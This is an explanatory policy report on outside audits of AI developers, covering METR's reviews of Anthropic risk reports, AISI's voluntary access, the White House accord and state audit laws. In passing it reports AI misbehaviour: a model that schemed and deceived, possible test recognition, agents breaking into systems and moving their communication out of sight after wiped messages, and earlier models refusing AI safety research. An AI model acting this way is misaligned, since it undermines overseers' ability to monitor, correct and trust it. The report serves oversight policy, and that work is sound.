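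For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Most reported ratios consistent with the rule of thumb, but many applicants had not stated their sex or race, and the missing data could often have concealed a ratio below 0.8. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers or auditors replaced each old report with the new one, which erased the record of whether a tool had improved.

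The state comptroller then audited the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

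The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but it declined to search for violations that nobody had complained about, saying it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. An agency that depends on complaints and receives almost none would have little such evidence even if violations were common.

For AI agents, the wording of the scope matters most. A law that applied only when an agent "substantially replaces" a person's decision would let developers avoid it in the same way. The draft standard for a coding agent prevents this by basing its scope on whether the model can run code or send network traffic, a fact that leaves a record.

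### Outside reviews of frontier developers

No law required the outside reviews of frontier developers that have been described most fully in public. In 2025 Anthropic began writing risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it asked METR to review some of them. METR also assessed four companies together in early 2026. In these reports, "sabotage" means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

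| | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Harmful agents inside four companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose METR | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR ran the project, and the companies agreed to take part |
| Time | 69 days, August to October 2025 | 21 days, February to March 2026 | 52 days, March to April 2026 | February to March 2026 |
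| Access | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one staff interview | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Unpublished supplement, including the questions in a staff survey | Internal models, their written reasoning and unpublished evidence |
| Scope | Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low | The same argument for a newer model | Anthropic's argument that the model could not automate research dangerously | Whether agents could deliberately cause harm, and whether they might try |
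| Right to publish | After Anthropic checked for confidential material | Anthropic could veto | Anthropic could veto | Companies approved the release of unpublished evidence but had no editorial control |
| Main finding | Agreed with the conclusion, but thought some reasoning overconfident | Agreed, but thought the model might have recognised the tests | Agreed, but judged the evidence inadequate | Expected agents to become much better at sustaining unauthorised operation |
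| Reported change | Anthropic corrected an account of its training and revised its report | Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped eight objections | METR expected Anthropic to correct a survey result | METR tentatively planned a repeat for late 2026 |

The most consequential correction came from a follow-up question. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Such a penalty might teach a model to leave those intentions out, and monitoring the reasoning would then be falsely reassuring. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible,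 and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with those of employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview and found no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much training had scaled up between models. So even with this much access, METR still relied on the company for some facts.

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that all five had changed their answers but worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

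METR re-examined the survey in its next review, this time with access to the questions and more detail about the follow-up. It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" (METR, 2026). The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 49% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%, so even 16 sincere answers of "unlikely" could not establish that the risk was very low.

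METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agrees with Anthropic's conclusion. METR had tested the model itself, and customers had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. It is useful to judge the conclusion separately from the argument, because a company that reaches the right answer by a weak method may reach the wrong one next time. But this evidence was available only because the model was already on sale. The review would have been much less reassuring if it had been required before release, and it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by the time METR finished.

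In its earlier review of Opus 4.6, METR also drew some confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. METR could not have known about the January break-in by an early version of the model, because Anthropic had not yet found it in its records. The incident might not have changed METR's view of catastrophic risk, but it would have belonged in the review's list of known misbehaviour. A reviewer who examines a company's argument will generally miss whatever the company has not found. METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, and in March 2026 that it extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of activity to nearly all of it.

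Anthropic could veto publication, but METR still criticised it. METR rephrased one point in the sabotage review to reveal less about the model's training, and Anthropic removed nothing from the later review. METR could also say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have been able to notice if it never appeared. But readers cannot tell how much the possibility of a veto influenced what METR wrote, and METR wants companies in future reviews to have the right to remove only sensitive details. The four-company assessment came closer to this. Participants could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no control over its conclusions, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a repost of METR's announcements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process as giving METR more editorial independence than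 its previous outside evaluations.

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived so readily, according to the model's system card. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it. In October 2026, METR reported that a three-week review had found gaps in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

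Outside review is still optional even at Anthropic, which has used it several times. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

### The UK institute's access

The government funds AISI, but developers give it access voluntarily, and it has no legal power to demand a model, a document or more time. Under the new rules in the Gujarat trial, auditors were paid independently and factories had to be audited, whereas AISI has only the independent funding.

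This arrangement has produced unwelcome findings, such as GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks in simulations. AISI also found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research. When Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused much less, METR asked what had caused the change. METR dropped its objection after Anthropic explained privately. Readers haven't seen the explanation, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

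Voluntary access also makes the absence of a published bad result hard to interpret, because a developer that expects one can offer a model late, withhold its most capable internal version or decline altogether. AISI could publicise a refusal, but it might then lose access to the next model. A government body with a right of entry would not face that risk.

### Which features went with useful findings

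The assessors who found something important had usually checked a claim against its underlying evidence. The French inspectors went into the factory, and the comptroller's staff reread audits that the city had already approved. METR found the miscounted answer after seeing how Anthropic ran the survey. None of these checks required advanced technology, but all required access to more than the finished report, and METR also needed enough time to ask a second question.

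The effect of each audit depended on what the assessors examined. METR's reviews of risk reports mainly improved the reports by correcting facts and removing weak arguments, while the review of OpenAI's monitoring led to more monitoring. A clearer risk report is valuable, especially to a regulator who has to rely on it, but it does not prevent an AI agent from misbehaving. This is a reason to spend scarce audit time on safeguards that assessors can test directly.

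Publication also let outsiders check the audits. New York employers had to post their audits, so researchers could show that the audits were incomplete. METR's readers can see which objections Anthropic resolved by changing its report. Even the French regulator did not receive TÜV Rheinland's annual reports, so it could not notice what the auditors had not examined.

These patterns are only suggestive. The table covers four assessments, all by METR and all of companies that had agreed to let it in. Developers with more to hide are less likely to volunteer, and those that do volunteer can steer an assessor towards questions they expect to answer well. Anthropic appears often because it repeatedly invited METR and let the results be published, so the errors found there are not evidence that its rivals make fewer. There are also too few cases to tell whether METR's findings came from its access,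 its skill or Anthropic's willingness to answer. The new audit mandates could eventually produce a less selective record if they do not let each company decide whether it is covered.

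## Who sets the standard and who may audit

Six leading AI companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire one every year. In both cases the developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither text specifies how much risk is too much, and no one has settled who will write that standard or who is qualified to apply it.

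### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino, the two-page text calls for four layers of control over frontier models. The accord gave no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

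| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
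| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor who started immediately might have no definite standard to judge the controls against. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had examined anything.

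The accord calls for an independent auditor, but the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, mentions only "an external auditor to monitor model safety". The difference matters because an auditor the company controls would provide only a first-party check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define independence, specify who is qualified or set out how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a developer's controls could therefore audit them. The objection is sound, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules requiring accreditation.

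A company that breaks its commitments under the accord faces no penalty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

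Its scope is better than its enforcement. The first layer applies during training and deals directly with models that break into other people's systems, as happened in the incidents of 2026. Illinois penalizes violations of its law, but the law would not cover many of those incidents.

### What the state laws require

California and New York passed laws on frontier developers before Illinois did. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, but only Illinois requires an audit. Other new laws in California and Virginia concern the auditors.

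| Law | What it does about audits | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but not to hire an auditor | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires an annual independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for auditors | The groups must first agree the standards |
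| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits | The state must first set up the register |
| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a state commission to study licensing for auditors and recommend legislation | Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027 |

The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The state senate had passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no house amendments to the senate's text. The law's audit rule applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

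The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* settles some of the questions the accord leaves open. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, follow generally accepted auditing standards, and report any conflicts of interest. However, the act does not expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design, and it does not limit how many years a firm can audit the same developer. Gujarat's old rules had such a time limit, but its audits were still unreliable.

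The audit covers only the section of the act on the developer's framework and public reports. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. But the developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor has to examine how the framework handles incidents but does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident to the state.

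The act also deals mostly with catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. An agent that enters a statistics portal and hurts nobody would count as a "critical safety incident" only if it also deceived its own developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. The case of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face is less clear, because they found new ways to communicate after staff wiped their messages.

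Auditors are entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work. This clearly covers documents, but the act does not mention interviews, planted violations or direct tests of a model. The developer can restrict auditors' notes and require them to read material on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Like the public, the attorney general, who enforces the act, is entitled only to the redacted copy and would presumably have to sue to see the rest.

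A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the audit rule covers, and is about the minimum Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost. A company would therefore lose little money by refusing the audit once, although it would have to explain the refusal to customers and investors. The possible penalty for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk may do more to deter dishonesty, since an auditor's report could provide the evidence.

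According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), starting in January 2027 developers must file disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers, but the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. A federal rule could replace the state's requirements before then, but only if it demanded equivalent audits and incident reports. The accord would not qualify, because it requires neither.

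California's SB 53 has only a thin first-year record. *Trust but Verify* credits the law with inspiring those in New York and Illinois, but says basic questions remain open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The state's first public summary of those reports is not due until 2027. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face incident cite the law to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously.

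The account of SB 813, AB 1405 and HB 797 comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the California bills. According to the coalition, California will register auditors, but SB 53 does not require anyone to hire them, while Illinois requires audits but has no register. The two approaches could work together if Illinois accepted auditors from California's register. Customers will learn little from the register alone until SB 813's working groups decide what an auditor must know. If AB 1405 defines an audit broadly, it could also stop academics and small non-profits from publishing unpaid checks like those that exposed the weakness of New York's hiring law.

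### A private regulator for frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts press reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what powers it would have over a company that ignored it.

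In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would receive models up to 30 days before release and test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to take part in order to release a model in the United States. Hassabis modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

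FINRA is a private organisation funded by the industry, but it has legal backing that the planned authority lacks. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of those rules, and firms can appeal to it against penalties. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that people from outside the industry must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

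The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. Without federal oversight, a developer that disliked a finding could leave the authority. The authority could examine only what its members chose to show it, and nobody outside the industry would have to approve its tests. A smaller rival that failed certification would have no public agency to appeal to. Competitors who agree on rules may also face antitrust claims, which would be easier to defend against if a government agency supervised them.

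The best argument for self-regulation is that the companies have the experts. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that government has too little expertise in AI, that its rules take too long, and that public institutions are poorly suited to the investment the science needs. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces his abstract, which calls this case serious but incomplete because audited self-regulation has recurring failures of its own. Speed is an advantage of self-regulation. The European committees fell so far behind that legislators postponed the law, whereas three companies could agree on a test for network gateways in weeks.

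Expertise is a weaker argument for letting the companies control the whole process. Much of what auditors have discovered required access and persistence more than rare technical skill. The work can also be divided among separate bodies. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose three authors include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, proposes funding the specifications entirely from outside the industry. AI companies could still pay for shared testing equipment, where their knowledge is most useful and their influence does less harm.

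Aiden Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the risk is real. If a certificate required a month of tests on expensive hardware, the companies that founded the standards body could afford it more easily than a new competitor.

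Capture can also happen without anyone planning it, because so few people understand the subject. One person who helped write *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and Dean Ball, who served on the paper's advisory group, has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but it means that many of the people qualified to write standards will at some point work for a company that has to meet them.

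### The constitutional limit

American law limits how much government power a private body can hold. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set terms for their competitors. In 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy that a private company helps to run, partly because a federal agency makes the final decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

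These cases suggest that the companies can run an authority without a supervisor as long as membership is voluntary. If Congress made the authority's approval mandatory for releasing a model, as in the later stage of Hassabis's proposal, the law would almost certainly require a government agency to have the final say. A supervisor is also necessary for public trust.

That supervisor may be less independent than it would once have been. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies, leaving them more open to partisan influence. A president who favoured a particular developer could pressure the agency that reviewed its results. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the agency to publish its reasons whenever its managers overruled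 technical staff, as happened at the Federal Aviation Administration with the 737 MAX.

Illinois avoids most of this problem because its private auditors only report, and the attorney general decides whether to sue. The bigger threat to its law is Congress, which has already tried to override state rules on AI. OpenAI has endorsed the three similar state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Large developers also gain from this, since one set of rules costs less to follow than fifty.

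### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

An AI auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar reason before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

| Who chooses and pays | Main advantage | Main weakness | Closest example |
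|---|---|---|---|
| The developer does both | Quick to arrange, and the developer can pick a specialist | The auditor needs the developer's goodwill | The accord and Illinois SB 315 |
| A neutral body assigns auditors and pays them from pooled fees | An honest report cannot lose the auditor a client | There must be enough qualified auditors to choose from | The Gujarat trial |
| An industry body does both | It can apply one set of tests to all its members | Those members provide its money | The planned Standards Authority |
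| A public agency does both | The law can give it a right of entry | It may lack skilled staff or face political pressure | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| An insurer does both | It loses money if it misses a risk | It cares only about the losses it covers | AIUC's work on insuring agents |

The Federation of American Scientists proposes the second arrangement, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. This resembles the reform that worked in Gujarat. The fund would be small, at $6 million a year if each of the accord's six signatories paid $1 million for an audit at AAL-2, though audits at AAL-3 might take it into the tens of millions. From 2027 Illinois will charge its large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, and legislators could extend the charge to cover auditors' fees.

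Because the proposed fee is "opt-in", a developer that expected a bad report could stay out and hire a friendlier auditor. The clearinghouse would then be left with the companies that least need auditing. A law like Illinois's could prevent this by accepting only audits that the clearinghouse had assigned.

Random assignment works only if every auditor in the pool can do the job. Gujarat had many firms that could measure chimney smoke, but few organisations can test whether an agent can escape its isolated environment. If three were qualified and one had helped to build the developer's monitor, only two would be left to draw from. A clearinghouse would therefore have to start with a short list, exclude auditors with conflicts and spend some of its money on training new auditors.

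Insurers have a financial reason to audit for risks they cover, but their liability is usually capped. Suppose a policy pays out at most $50 million, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the public $10 billion. An audit that halved the risk would save the insurer an average of $25,000 a year and the public $5 million. The insurer would not pay $1 million for that audit, even though it would be worth that price to the public. Insurers are better placed to audit for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from unauthorised refunds or deleted databases.

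Whoever chooses the auditors will need a way to test their competence. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave while assurance professionals know how to check controls and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Her example is a joint product from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' association. It combines an established security examination with AIUC-1 certification and retests agents every quarter. Both organisations and Desai's own firm have a commercial interest in such services. A licence that only large accounting firms could afford would exclude small research groups such as METR, which has produced some of the most useful findings so far. Licensing auditors for particular tasks, such as testing a gateway or reviewing a company's records, would let small groups qualify for the work they do best.

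### Developers in other countries

An American audit law has limited reach abroad. Foreign inspections can be hard even when the criteria are well established, as they are in accounting. For more than a decade, China kept American inspectors from fully examining the Chinese firms that audited companies listed on American stock exchanges. It agreed to full access only in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove the companies from those exchanges.

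Governments have less leverage over an AI developer that releases its model's weights. Illinois can penalise a company that sells a service there without filing the required documents, but anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers. The strongest open models come from Chinese developers, so this gap in leverage is substantial. A state could require audits of the companies that host such a model for paying customers. Those audits could cover the host's gateways, permissions and logs, but they could not establish what the developer did during training.

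Secrecy makes inspection harder still. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every leading model would become a major target for spies, and that its findings could be national security secrets. Governments are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors collect such secrets. The article also expects allies in Europe and Asia to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Frazier thinks other countries may accept an independent system more readily than one run solely by the US government. Both could be right, since a body can be separate from the government and still depend on American companies.

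Countries could instead recognise each other's auditors, as they often do with laboratories that test appliances. This would work best for safeguards that auditors everywhere can test the same way, such as a stop control. Governments are moving slowly in that direction. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, and on 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain will pursue it while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Governments would still have to negotiate whose auditors may enter whose companies.
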